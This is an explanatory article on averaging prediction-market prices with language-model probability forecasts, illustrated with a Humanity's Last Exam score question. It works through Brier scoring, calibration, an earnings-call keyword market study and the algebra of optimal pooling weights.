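# Combining prediction-market prices with language-model forecasts of AI capability milestones

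## The two forecasts and how they are scored

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on whether an event will happen, and they commonly read a contract's price as the probability of the event. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will also give a probability when asked. Combining the two forecasts means taking a weighted average of them, in the hope that it will be more accurate than either alone. The forecasts here are of capability milestones, which are checkable events in AI progress, such as a model reaching a specified score on a particular test by a given date. Direct evidence on milestones appears to be scarce, so much of the case for combining forecasts is inferred from other kinds of question.

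### A question to work with

Will a public model score at least 80% on Humanity's Last Exam by December 31, 2026?

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models, with 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), presented it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* as a replacement for older tests on which models already scored above 90%. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, the best model at launch, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%, and by February 12, 2026 the record was 48.4%. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields. At launch, the makers wrote that it was "plausible" for models to pass 50% by the end of 2025. That forecast is hard to score without a numerical probability, because "plausible"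 could mean 20% or 70%.

The figure to beat is now much higher. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 74.2% "with tools", meaning that it could use outside aids such as web search. Fable 5.2 counts as public because Anthropic made it available to all users on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Within ten days, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*) and Google released Gemini 4 Neon (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). Anyone pricing the question should look up those two models' scores before treating 74.2% as the record.

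The threshold appears to be 5.8 points away, but the distance depends on whose score is used. *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 61.4%, while Anthropic reports 67.7% with tools. It puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 59.1%, compared with Anthropic's 65.6%. Measured from 61.4%, the threshold is 18.6 points away. In *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, Zoom criticizes Scale AI's official leaderboard for leaving out tool use. The exam also has a second version. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE in its composite index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions.

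These details can change a price a lot. Accrue's *Will an Anthropic Claude model score at least 55% on Humanity's Last Exam?* shows a contract with a deadline of June 30, 2026 and a price of 4 cents for Yes. Yet in May 2026 another leaderboard listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 64.7%. The most likely explanation is that the contract accepted only scores on Scale AI's leaderboard. If so, the price was mostly a forecast of what Scale AI would list, and only partly of what Claude could do.

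For the running example, let the original 2,500-question exam count, with tools allowed, and let the developer's published score settle the matter.

### From a contract to a probability

A Yes contract pays 100 cents if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If it trades at 40 cents, the implied probability is 40%, or m = 0.40 (m for market price). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) explains this reading of prices on exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi through traders' incentives. Someone who believes the true chance is 50% expects to make 10 cents on every contract bought at 40, and their buying pushes the price up. Someone who believes it is 30% expects to make the same amount by selling, which pushes the price down. The price settles where neither side expects enough profit to keep trading, though fees, long waits and thin trading can hold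 it away from what traders believe.

An exchange displays more than one price, however, and on a quiet market the choice among them matters. Kalshi lists real contracts on the highest HLE score before the end of 2026. Octagon's *Highest score on Humanity's Last Exam before Dec 31, 2026?* (2026), a machine-written page that tracks them, recorded prices for the "at least 80%" contract on May 21. The best offer to buy (the bid) was 14 cents, the best offer to sell (the ask) was 15 cents, and the last trade was at 11 cents. The last trade may have been weeks old, so the midpoint between the bid and ask, 14.5 cents, better reflects what traders would accept at that moment.

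Last prices were even less reliable for the neighboring contracts. Nobody had traded "at least 70%", so its last price showed as zero, although the bid was 30 cents and the ask was 31. The last price was 7 cents for "at least 90%" and 6 cents for "at least 85%". These cannot both be correct probabilities, because any model that reaches 90% has also reached 85%.

A crowd forecast differs from a market price, although people often quote the two side by side. On a platform without trading, such as Metaculus, each participant enters a probability and the platform combines the entries, for instance by taking the median, which counts each entry equally. If five people enter 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90, the median is 0.40, and it stays at 0.40 if the person who entered 0.90 raises it to 0.99. On a market, that person could keep buying and move the price, so people who stake more have more influence.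 A result about averaging a language model's forecast with a market price therefore need not hold for averaging it with a crowd forecast.

### Asking a model

The model forecast, l, is the probability that an LLM gives for the event. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, define the task formally. Let Z be 1 if the question resolves Yes and 0 if it resolves No, let τ be the date of resolution, and let I be the information available before the moment t at which the forecaster answers. The forecast is then an estimate of

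P(Z = 1 | I), with t earlier than τ.

In practice, a person writes a prompt that contains the question, the rule for resolving it and the date, and tells the language model to finish with a number between 0 and 1. The model's output varies from run to run, so it makes sense to ask several times and average the answers.

The contents of I make a large difference to the forecast. In the simplest setup, the model has only the prompt and what it learned in training. A model whose training data ended in February 2026 would use 48.4% as the HLE record and assign a low probability to 80% by December. Supplying current information fixes this, and Levy tried two ways of doing so. In one, a second model with internet access wrote a summary for each question. In the other, the forecasting model could open Wikipedia articles as they stood on a chosen date. The dated articles matter for tests on past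 questions, because a model with free access to the web could look up the answers. Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model. Xu and colleagues point out that this can also happen through the training data, when that data includes text about the outcome.

The market price may or may not be in I. A forecast is blind if the model makes it without seeing the price, and price-informed if the model sees the price first. Octagon publishes its model's probability next to each Kalshi price, and on eight of the nine HLE contracts its figure was within three percentage points of the last trade. This suggests a price-informed forecast, though two independent forecasters could agree that well. For "at least 80%", Octagon's model gave 13.1%. When the forecast and the price are within a few points of each other, their average barely differs from either.

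### The weighted average

The linear pool is the standard name for a weighted average of probabilities:

p = (1 − w)m + wl

Here the model weight w is the share given to the model forecast, and the rest goes to the market. The value w = 0.3 comes from a 2026 study of prediction markets about which keywords executives would say in earnings calls.

Now some invented numbers for the running question. Say the market price is 0.40, the model forecast is 0.60 and w is 0.3. Then

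p = 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46.

The pool starts at the market price and moves three tenths of the way toward the model.

With the real figures from May, the same formula combines Octagon's 0.131 and the midpoint price of 0.145 into a pool of 0.141. If the last trade price of 0.11 replaces the midpoint, the pool is 0.116. The choice of price therefore moves the result by about two and a half percentage points, whereas adding the model moves it by less than one in either case.

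### Scoring one question, then many

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for probabilities. Code the outcome o as 1 for Yes and 0 for No, take the squared difference (p − o)² for each question, and average over all the questions. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, as Levy notes. For the invented forecasts above, the scores are:

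| Forecast | Probability | Score if Yes | Score if No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.40 | 0.3600 | 0.1600 |
| Model forecast | 0.60 | 0.1600 | 0.3600 |
| Linear pool | 0.46 | 0.2916 | 0.2116 |

The pool necessarily comes second in both columns, because a weighted average lies between its two inputs and the outcome is 0 or 1, at one end of the scale. The pool is therefore closer to the outcome than one input and farther from it than the other, unless the inputs agree, in which case all three tie. On any single question, picking the right source would have scored better than averaging.

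A single question is a poor judge of a probability anyway. Levy uses the roll of a die: the right forecast for a six is 1/6, yet a forecaster who says 0 will get the better score on five rolls out of six. The sixth roll is what exposes the mistake. Saying 0 costs 1 on that roll and nothing on the others, an average of 0.167 in the long run; saying 1/6 averages 0.139. More generally, if the true chance is q, then a forecast of p has an expected score of

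q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term reflects chance, which no forecaster can remove. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster does best by reporting their honest belief. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper.

The pool can score best over several questions even if it comes second on each. Suppose two questions get exactly the forecasts in the table, and one resolves Yes and the other No. The market and the model each average (0.36 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.26, while the pool averages (0.2916 + 0.2116) / 2 = 0.2516, which is better. Each source made one large error, and squaring gives large errors extra weight. Across the two questions, the pool therefore gained more by improving on the worse forecasts than it lost by falling short of the better ones.

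The pool does not always score better than both forecasts. If three of four questions with the same forecasts resolve Yes, the average scores are 0.21 for the model, 0.2716 for the pool and 0.31 for the market. The pool then beats the market but does worse than the model alone.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses. Checking this means sorting past forecasts by the stated probability and counting. The following record is invented:

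| Stated probability | Questions | Resolved Yes | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.40 | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 0.60 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 0.90 | 40 | 32 | 80% |

This forecaster is well calibrated in the middle of the probability range and overconfident at the ends. Its Brier score averages 0.17 on the 40 questions in the bottom row, and would have averaged 0.16 if it had forecast 0.80 for each of them. Recalibration means fitting a curve that makes such corrections automatically.

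Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster good. Half of the 180 events in the table happened, so a forecaster who said 50% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, with a score of 0.25. The overconfident forecaster scores better, at 0.209, because it separates likely events from unlikely ones. Xu and colleagues therefore aim for forecasts that are as sharp as possible (close to 0 or 1) while staying calibrated, and say that LLM forecasters often have trouble with calibration. Calibration is also hard to measure for AI milestones, because a table like this needs dozens of resolved questions per row. The nine HLE contracts on Kalshi add little, since the year's highest score settles all nine.

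### What it means to beat both sources

The claim that an average "beats either source alone" should mean that the pool has a lower average Brier score than the better of its two inputs. Beating the market is not enough. In the four-question example, the pool did so but scored worse than the model, so the sensible choice would have been to use the model alone. All three forecasts must also be compared on the same questions, with the price and the model forecast recorded at the same moment. A price from Friday reflects four more days of news than a model forecast from the preceding Monday.

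The other requirement is that nobody used the test questions to set the weight w. A weight of 0 reproduces the market and a weight of 1 reproduces the model, so a search for the best w on a set of past questions includes both inputs among its options. The combination it selects will therefore score at least as well as the better input on those questions, even if the model forecasts are noise.

On the four questions above, the search would pick w = 1, which uses only the model forecast. Suppose the next four questions get the same forecasts and three of them resolve No. The model forecast then has an average score of 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the market. Keeping w at 0.3 would have given 0.2316, which is much better than the model forecast alone but still worse than the market.

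## The method used for earnings-call keyword markets

The 30% model weight in the earlier examples comes from an experiment in *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used Kalshi's "mention markets", where people trade contracts on what company executives will say. Each contract names a company, one of its earnings calls (the quarterly calls in which executives discuss results with investors) and a keyword. A Yes contract pays out if the official transcript contains the exact keyword or its plural. A slash means "or", so for "EV / Electric Vehicle" either term counts.

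Some of these contracts leave almost nothing to forecast. A week before Apple's call in July 2025, Yes on "iPhone" cost 99 cents and Yes on "China" cost 91. Others were less certain. Yes on "M3", the name of an Apple chip, cost 47 cents, and Yes on "Streaming" cost 36. Apple's executives said "streaming" but not "M3", so the cheaper of these two contracts paid out.

Kim and colleagues collected 856 contracts on 70 calls by 50 companies between April and December 2025, about twelve contracts per call. For each contract, they used the most recent Yes price at or before a cutoff seven days before the call. If a contract was rarely traded, that price may have been old, as with the HLE contracts in May. The paper has no data on bids, offers or trading volume that would show how often this happened. Stale prices would make the market look less accurate than it was, and so easier to beat.

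The forecasting model was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, without extra training. Its input was the transcript of the company's previous earnings call and up to 100 news items from a web search, each reduced to a title, snippet, source and date.

### From a blind forecast to an average

Kim and colleagues began with blind forecasts. They prompted GPT-5.1 to act as a financial analyst and give its reasoning, then a Yes or No, then a probability from 0 to 100. Given only the question, the model had a Brier score of 0.2635, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Adding news lowered the score to 0.2372, adding the previous call's transcript lowered it to 0.2038, and adding both lowered it to 0.1991. River Markets, a company with a co-author on the study, says transcripts help because managers return to the same products and priorities quarter after quarter.

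Next, the researchers added the market price to the same prompt without explaining how to use it. The score improved to 0.1674, which was still worse than the 0.1402 the model would have scored by repeating the price unchanged.

They then wrote a new prompt, called market-conditioned prompting. In it, they describe the price as the collective expectation of traders and ask the model to decide from the transcript and the news whether that price is too high, too low or fair, then give a final probability. The price serves as a prior, a starting probability that new evidence revises. The revised forecasts scored 0.1470.

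River Markets credits the improvement to the instruction to reason from the prior, since the model had the same information both times. But the new prompt also includes the statement that the market is "often right" and instructions to be calibrated and to lean toward the market price when uncertain. Leaning toward the price would have improved the score by itself, because the price was the better forecast. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from reading the evidence better and how much from deferring more to the market.

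The last step was the linear pool, with 70% of the weight on the market price and 30% on the revised forecast. The pool scored 0.1392, slightly better than the market.

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error | On the right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, question only | 0.2635 | 0.1993 | 63.1% |
| Blind, with news | 0.2372 | 0.1387 | 66.2% |
| Blind, with transcript | 0.2038 | 0.1105 | 70.0% |
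| Blind, with transcript and news | 0.1991 | 0.0928 | 70.1% |
| Price added as plain text | 0.1674 | 0.0705 | 74.4% |
| Price as a prior to revise | 0.1470 | 0.0514 | 78.2% |
| Market price alone | 0.1402 | 0.0651 | 79.8% |
| 70% market, 30% revised forecast | 0.1392 | 0.0666 | 80.3% |

The gain over the market, which River Markets calls "modest", is 0.0010, or about 0.7% of the market's score. Summed over all 856 contracts, the gain is roughly 0.86, which is less than the penalty for a single forecast of 0% on something that then happens. The average fell on the correct side of 50% for about four more contracts than the market did.

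The average was slightly less well calibrated than either of its inputs, which can happen with averages. Its calibration error was 0.0666, against 0.0651 for the market and 0.0514 for the revised forecast. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across ten probability ranges, weighted by the number of forecasts in each. (The invented forecaster in the earlier calibration table would have an error of 0.044, because it has a gap of ten percentage points on 80 of the 180 questions and none on the rest.) Someone who cared mainly about calibration would have preferred the revised forecast, even though its Brier score was worse than the market's.

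### Where the model and the market disagreed

The revised forecast and the price fell on the same side of 50% on 786 of the contracts. Kim and colleagues looked at the other 70 separately. When two forecasts lie on opposite sides of 50%, the one on the side of the outcome always gets the better Brier score, so comparing scores on these 70 contracts amounts to counting how often each forecast was right.

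| Market price | Model right | Market right | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 5 | 13 | 28% |
| 50% to 60% | 17 | 13 | 57% |
| 60% to 70% | 5 | 3 | 63% |
| Above 70% | 1 | 13 | 7% |
| All prices | 28 | 42 | 40% |

Overall, the market was right more often than the model. The model did better only at market prices between 50% and 70%, where it was right in 22 of 38 cases. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model helps most when traders are undecided, but the evidence is thin. A fair coin would get 22 or more out of 38 about one time in five. The results also group all prices from 0% to 50% together, so they don't show how the model did between 40% and 50%, where traders were just as undecided.

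The direction of the revisions seems at least as important. In all 22 of those successes, the price was above 50% and the model lowered the probability to below 50%. When the model instead raised the probability from below 50% to above it, it was wrong 13 times out of 18. The paper's own example, however, is an upward revision. The price is 45%, the model raises the forecast to 80%, the average is 55.5%, and the keyword appears. The prompt may have encouraged downward revisions, because its probability scale labels 30 to 49 "Uncertain" and 50 to 79 "Likely", which could lead a model with mixed evidence to answer just below 50%.

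The table also helps explain how the average could improve on a revised forecast that was worse than the market. The price has 70% of the weight, so when it is above about 71%, the average stays above 50% even if the model answers 0%. Almost all of the model's worst errors of direction were in that region, where it was right in only one of its 14 disagreements with the market. The average stayed on the same side of 50% as the market there, and the model had some influence only when the price was nearer the middle. That influence was limited, since at a price of 55% the model had to answer below about 38% to bring the average under 50%.

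### Blind and price-informed forecasts

The forecast that received the 30% weight was itself made using the market price. The price therefore enters the average twice, directly and through the revised forecast, so the model's independent contribution is smaller than the 30% weight suggests.

Some algebra shows by how much. Let b be the blind forecast, and suppose that after receiving the price m the model settles a fraction a of the way from m toward b. Its revised forecast is then r = m + a(b − m), and the average is

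p = 0.7m + 0.3r = m + 0.3a(b − m).

The blind forecast has an effective weight of 0.3a in the final average. In the invented HLE example, the market price is 0.40 and the blind forecast is 0.60. If the model moves halfway to the market price, a is 0.5, the revised forecast is 0.50 and the average is 0.43. Putting 30% on the blind forecast instead gives 0.46, which is twice as far from the market price. Kim and colleagues do not report a, and a real model may not always revise by the same fraction. But applying their 70:30 split to a blind forecast is a different method, and it probably moves the result further from the market price.

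The paper does not report a score for an average of the market price and a blind forecast, though the researchers had both sets of numbers. It is hard to guess how that average would have done. The blind forecast scored 0.1991, making it much less accurate than the revised one. But its errors were probably less correlated with the market's, and *TimeSeek* (2026) cites a long literature in which combining partly independent forecasts often reduces error.

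The nearest comparison is *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast 31 Metaculus questions, then revised their forecasts after seeing the human crowd's median. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's first forecast with the crowd median did better still, at 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2. Both differences were statistically significant.

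This result favors blind forecasts but isn't conclusive for Kim and colleagues' method. Schoenegger and colleagues used few questions, models from 2023, and a crowd median rather than a market price. They also compared their average with the revised forecast by itself, whereas Kim and colleagues used the market price a second time by averaging it with the revised forecast.

Some published scores for LLM forecasters come from models that see market prices, and others come from models that don't. On ForecastBench, a continuously updated benchmark, "tournament" models receive the current market forecast and "baseline" models do not, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Every model in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) receives the latest contract prices and trading volumes. A model that sees the market price can match the market's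 accuracy by copying it, in which case averaging the model's forecast with the price gives the same price.

### Reasons for caution

Kim and colleagues give no confidence interval for the gain of 0.0010, so it could be due to chance. They say they chose the 70:30 weighting on "a held-out split", with similar results for market weights from 60% to 80%. They don't say how many contracts that split contained, or whether it kept all the contracts on one call together. The 70 disagreements make up 8.2% of the data, so the comparison covered all 856 contracts. If the held-out contracts were among them, some contracts were used both to choose the weighting and to test it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a cleaner procedure, in which the researchers set the weights by regression and tested the combination by leaving out one question at a time. On a set of liquid markets, the LLM received about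 a third of the weight, close to Kim and colleagues' 30%, and the combination did better than either input alone.

The market's score is also inconsistent. It is 0.1402 in two tables but 0.1441 in the text. The higher number would make the gain 0.0049, almost five times as large. River Markets uses 0.1402 in its later account, so 0.1441 is probably a mistake.

Leakage is harder to assess. The researchers say the model received only information from before the cutoff, but they don't explain how they ensured this for the news items. A date filter may not be enough. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) explains that websites rewrite their pages and search engines reindex them, so a search today can't recover exactly what a reader would have found on a past date. Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, count this general kind of leakage among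 the main reasons to distrust tests of LLM forecasters.

A little leakage could produce the result. Suppose a snippet reveals that an executive said a keyword, and the model raises its forecast from 45% to 95%. The average rises to 60%, and its squared error is 0.14 lower than the market's. About six such contracts would account for the entire gain. Leakage through the training data looks less likely. The paper doesn't state GPT-5.1's training cutoff, but a model that had memorized the outcomes would be unlikely to score as poorly as 0.2635 from the question alone.

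Several authors have a commercial interest in the subject. One works for Kalshi, which runs the markets, and three work for the company LinqAlpha. Another is listed under the University of California, Berkeley, in the paper and under River Markets on that company's own list of research. These ties make an independent replication more valuable, though they are not evidence of bias, and anyone can check the outcomes against public transcripts.

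### How AI milestones differ

Kim and colleagues did not test their method on AI milestones. Whether it would work on the HLE question depends on how closely that question resembles a keyword contract. What follows is inference.

The most obvious difference is how long before resolution the prices were taken. The keyword prices date from a week before the call, when a company's vocabulary is largely settled. Octagon's HLE prices date from more than seven months before the deadline, and the record score on that exam can rise a long way in that time. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that the calibration of prices on Kalshi and Polymarket varies with both the subject and the time left to resolution. A market weight that suits keywords a week ahead may therefore be too high or too low for benchmark scores more than seven months ahead.

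Companies also hold an earnings call every quarter, which gives the forecaster precedents and the researcher hundreds of outcomes. But a model passes 80% on HLE for the first time only once. The closest equivalent in AI is probably the release of a new model, since developers tend to publish scores on many of the same benchmarks each time. "Will this company's next model score above 80%?" can be asked at each release, so it would suit the method better than a question about a single record.

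Finding relevant text is a bigger problem. The transcript contributed most of the accuracy of the blind forecasts, and once GPT-5.1 had it, adding news improved the score by only 0.0047. AI milestones have no equivalent document. Past scores and release announcements show a trend, but they don't indicate the next result in the way that one earnings call indicates what will be said on the next. The news-only forecasts, which scored 0.2372, may be a fairer guide to how well a blind model could forecast milestones.

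Giving a model more to read could make its forecasts of AI milestones worse, because much of what people write about unreleased AI models is speculation. Ye and colleagues gave nine models access to a frozen archive of Reddit posts from before each forecast date and tested them on 216 resolved Polymarket contracts. Access improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine. It helped where Reddit had discussed the event beforehand, but where the posts were only speculation, reading them made the forecasts worse.

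Keyword contracts are also unusually easy to settle, because someone only has to search a transcript for the keyword. The HLE question needs rules about which version of the exam counts, whether tools are allowed and whose score is used, but it is still far clearer than "Will AI be misaligned?" Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* lists that question among important ones that markets neglect, some of them because they are hard to resolve. Precise rules don't guarantee a sensible outcome. NPR's *Feds probe 'mention markets' amid White House Kalshi controversy* (2026) describes a Kalshi contract on who would attend the World Cup final. It paid out on Brad Pitt, who wasn't there, because news organizations named in the rules had mistakenly reported that he was.

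The two kinds of contract are alike in that the people a contract is about can decide its outcome. In October 2025, within the study's period, Coinbase's chief executive Brian Armstrong ended an earnings call by reading out words that people had bet on, in a market worth $84,000, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). No transcript or news item from a week earlier could have helped a model foresee that. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission has since begun reviewing mention markets over the risk of manipulation. NPR found that earnings-call contracts were still offered in August 2026. In November, Kalshi paused contracts on what President Trump will say, following an order from the commission, according to CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order*.

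An AI developer has similar power over the HLE question, because its own published score determines the outcome. It could turn a Yes into a No by publishing in January instead of December. Its employees would also know the score before anyone else, and if some of them traded on it, the price would reflect information that no outside model could find in public text. That would be a reason to give the market more than 70% of the weight.

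## When a weighted average beats both inputs

In the earnings-call experiment, the revised forecast scored worse than the market price, but a weighted average with 30% on the forecast scored slightly better than the price alone. An exact identity shows how this can happen, using only the two Brier scores and the disagreement D, the mean squared difference between the market price and the model forecast. It holds for any set of yes-or-no questions, including those about AI milestones.

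### The identity

Take one question with outcome o. The pool's error is the weighted average of the two inputs' errors:

p − o = (1 − w)(m − o) + w(l − o).

Squaring both sides gives

(p − o)² = (1 − w)²(m − o)² + w²(l − o)² + 2w(1 − w)(m − o)(l − o).

The last term contains the product of the two errors. Since m − l is the difference between those errors, (m − l)² equals (m − o)² + (l − o)² − 2(m − o)(l − o). Solving this for the product and substituting it leaves

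(p − o)² = (1 − w)(m − o)² + w(l − o)² − w(1 − w)(m − l)².

Averaging over all the questions turns the squares into Brier scores (B) and the last square into D:

B_pool = (1 − w)B_market + wB_model − w(1 − w)D.

The first two terms add up to the expected score from picking one source at random for each question, choosing the model with probability w. The third term is how much averaging improves on that score. The improvement is never negative, and it grows as the two sources disagree more.

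For example, the invented HLE forecasts of 0.40 and 0.60 have a squared difference of 0.04, so at w = 0.3 pooling lowers the expected score by 0.21 × 0.04 = 0.0084. If the question resolves Yes, the lottery has an expected score of 0.3000 and the pool scores 0.2916, as in the earlier table.

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, called the disagreement term "ambiguity" and pointed out that measuring it doesn't require knowing the outcomes. An analyst can therefore calculate D for a set of AI milestones while every question in it is still open, but can calculate the two Brier scores only after the questions resolve.

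### The best weight

Let E be the model's excess score, B_model − B_market. Subtracting the market's score from both sides of the identity gives

B_pool − B_market = wE − w(1 − w)D.

When w is very small, 1 − w is close to 1, so the right-hand side is roughly w(E − D). A little of the model therefore helps if E is smaller than D, and hurts if E is larger. **A worse model improves on the market only if its excess Brier score is smaller than the disagreement.**

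Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w* = 1/2 − E/(2D).

The best pool is the market alone if the formula gives a negative number, and the model alone if it gives more than 1. Between 0 and 1, the gain over the market is w*²D.

Two equally accurate sources each get half the weight, and the pool beats both by D/4, the most a linear pool can gain over its better input. As the model's excess grows, the gain shrinks faster than the model's weight. A model whose excess is half of D still gets a weight of 0.25, but the gain drops to D/16.

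If the weight is fixed in advance, the condition is stricter, and the pool beats the market only if E is less than (1 − w)D. Equivalently, the pool beats the market at any weight between zero and twice w*, and does worse at larger weights.

When the model is the better source, E is negative, w* is above one half, and the market price gets positive weight only if the market's excess score is smaller than D. The gain over the model is then (1 − w*)²D. In the earlier example where three of four questions resolved Yes, the market scored 0.31, the model scored 0.21 and D was 0.04. The market's excess score of 0.10 was larger than D, so no weighted average could have beaten the model.

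The idea of a best weight comes from economics. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set. Their weights depend on the size of each source's errors and the correlation between them. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, notes that a regression with weights constrained to sum to one gives the same weights.

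For a market and a model, that regression has one predictor and no constant. It regresses o − m, the difference between each outcome and the price, on l − m, the difference between the model's forecast and the price. The slope is w*, which is positive if outcomes tended to fall on the model's side of the price. If the price is calibrated and already reflects all the information in the model's forecast, the model's departures from the price don't help predict the outcome. E then equals D on average, and the best weight is zero even if the model scores well on its own.

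Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, built a model of Italian league football matches from past goals and compared it with bookmakers' closing odds. The model's Brier score, summed over home win, draw and away win, was 0.5862, which is 2.5% worse than the bookmakers' 0.5717. The best weight for the model was 0.000, both in the seasons used for fitting and in the seasons held back for testing. The revised earnings-call forecast, by contrast, improved the average even though it was 4.9% worse than its market. The two cases don't match exactly, because Pitcan used a different score and a different kind of average (logarithmic pooling, described below), but they still show that the gap between a model's score and the market's is a poor guide to how much weight the model should get.

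Pitcan also allowed negative weights, which amount to betting against the model. The best weight in the fitting seasons was −0.225, but its improvement in the test seasons was too small to distinguish from chance.

### The earnings-call numbers

Kim and colleagues do not report D, but their scores imply it. At w = 0.3, the lottery between the market price and the revised forecast would have averaged

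0.7 × 0.1402 + 0.3 × 0.1470 = 0.14224.

The pool scored 0.1392, an improvement of 0.00304. That improvement must equal 0.21D, so D is about 0.0145. The square root of D is 0.12, so the revised forecast typically differed from the price by around 12 percentage points.

The excess score, 0.0068, is a little under half of D. The best weight is therefore

w* = 0.5 − 0.0068 / (2 × 0.0145) ≈ 0.27,

and the largest possible gain is 0.27² × 0.0145, or about 0.001. The researchers' choice of 0.3 achieved nearly all of it. A better weight could not have rescued the result from being small, because the forecasts themselves had no more to give.

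These figures are weak evidence that the market's true score was 0.1402 rather than 0.1441. With 0.1402, the implied gain is close to 0.001 at model weights of w = 0.2 and w = 0.3, and still 0.00075 at w = 0.4. That fits the researchers' remark that results were similar for market weights from 60% to 80%. With 0.1441, the best model weight would be about 0.45, and the gain would still be rising at 0.4. The evidence is weak because the remark concerns a separate split of the data.

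The blind forecast, which scored 0.1991, needs a much larger D to justify any weight. Its excess is 0.0589, so D must be above 0.0589, a typical gap of more than 24 percentage points from the price. For a weight of 0.3, D must exceed 0.0589 / 0.7 = 0.084, a typical gap of 29 points.

By a rough estimate, the blind forecast would have passed the first test and failed the second. Suppose again that GPT-5.1 always moved a fraction a of the way from the price to its blind forecast. The revised forecast is then a linear pool with weight a, and its disagreement with the price is a² times the blind forecast's. Putting both facts into the identity gives a ≈ 0.43 and a D of about 0.077 for the blind forecast. The best weight for the blind forecast would have been 0.12, with the same gain of about 0.001. A weight of 0.3 would have produced a score of about 0.1418, worse than the market alone. These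 figures are only indicative, but they are a reason not to give a blind forecast 30% of the weight.

### Shared errors

Combining two sources can be worthwhile in one case and hardly worthwhile in another, even if their scores are the same in both. The following questions are invented.

| Set | Outcome | Market | Model | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| A | No | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
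| A | Yes | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| A | No | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B | No | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B | Yes | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B | No | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The market and the model each score 0.21 in both sets. In set A, they do well on the same two questions and badly on the same two, so D is only 0.04 and averaging lowers the score only to 0.20. In set B, the model does best where the market does worst, so D is 0.20 and the average scores 0.16. If the model's score were 0.05 worse in each set and D were unchanged, the model's best weight would be 0 in set A and 0.375 in set B.

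*Forecast combinations* describes the ideal case as one where the forecasts fall on opposite sides of the truth, so that their errors cancel. This can happen with two forecasts of airline passenger numbers but not with two probabilities, because the outcome is 0 or 1 and both probabilities lie on the same side of it. All the benefit of averaging probabilities therefore has to come from the two forecasts being wrong on different questions.

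Sources that rely on the same information tend to be wrong together. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) reports an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of COVID-19 case models submitted to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Most of the models used similar methods and the same few data series. The agency's combined forecast of deaths drew on dozens of models, yet it was only 1% more accurate than the best of them. Traders and language models forecasting an AI benchmark probably have a similar problem, since both use the same leaderboards and release announcements.

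In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) combined five AI forecasters on 113 questions from the Metaculus AI Benchmark, a tournament for AI forecasters whose questions are mostly not about AI. They scored the combinations on a scale where answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving Grok 4 out of the best combination lowered the score by 1.7 points, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was third in accuracy, but its forecasts differed more from the others. The researchers picked the best combination on the same questions they used to score it and give no confidence intervals, so the ranking of the models' contributions is more trustworthy than the sizes of those contributions. By the same logic, the most accurate language model isn't necessarily the best one to combine with a market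 price.

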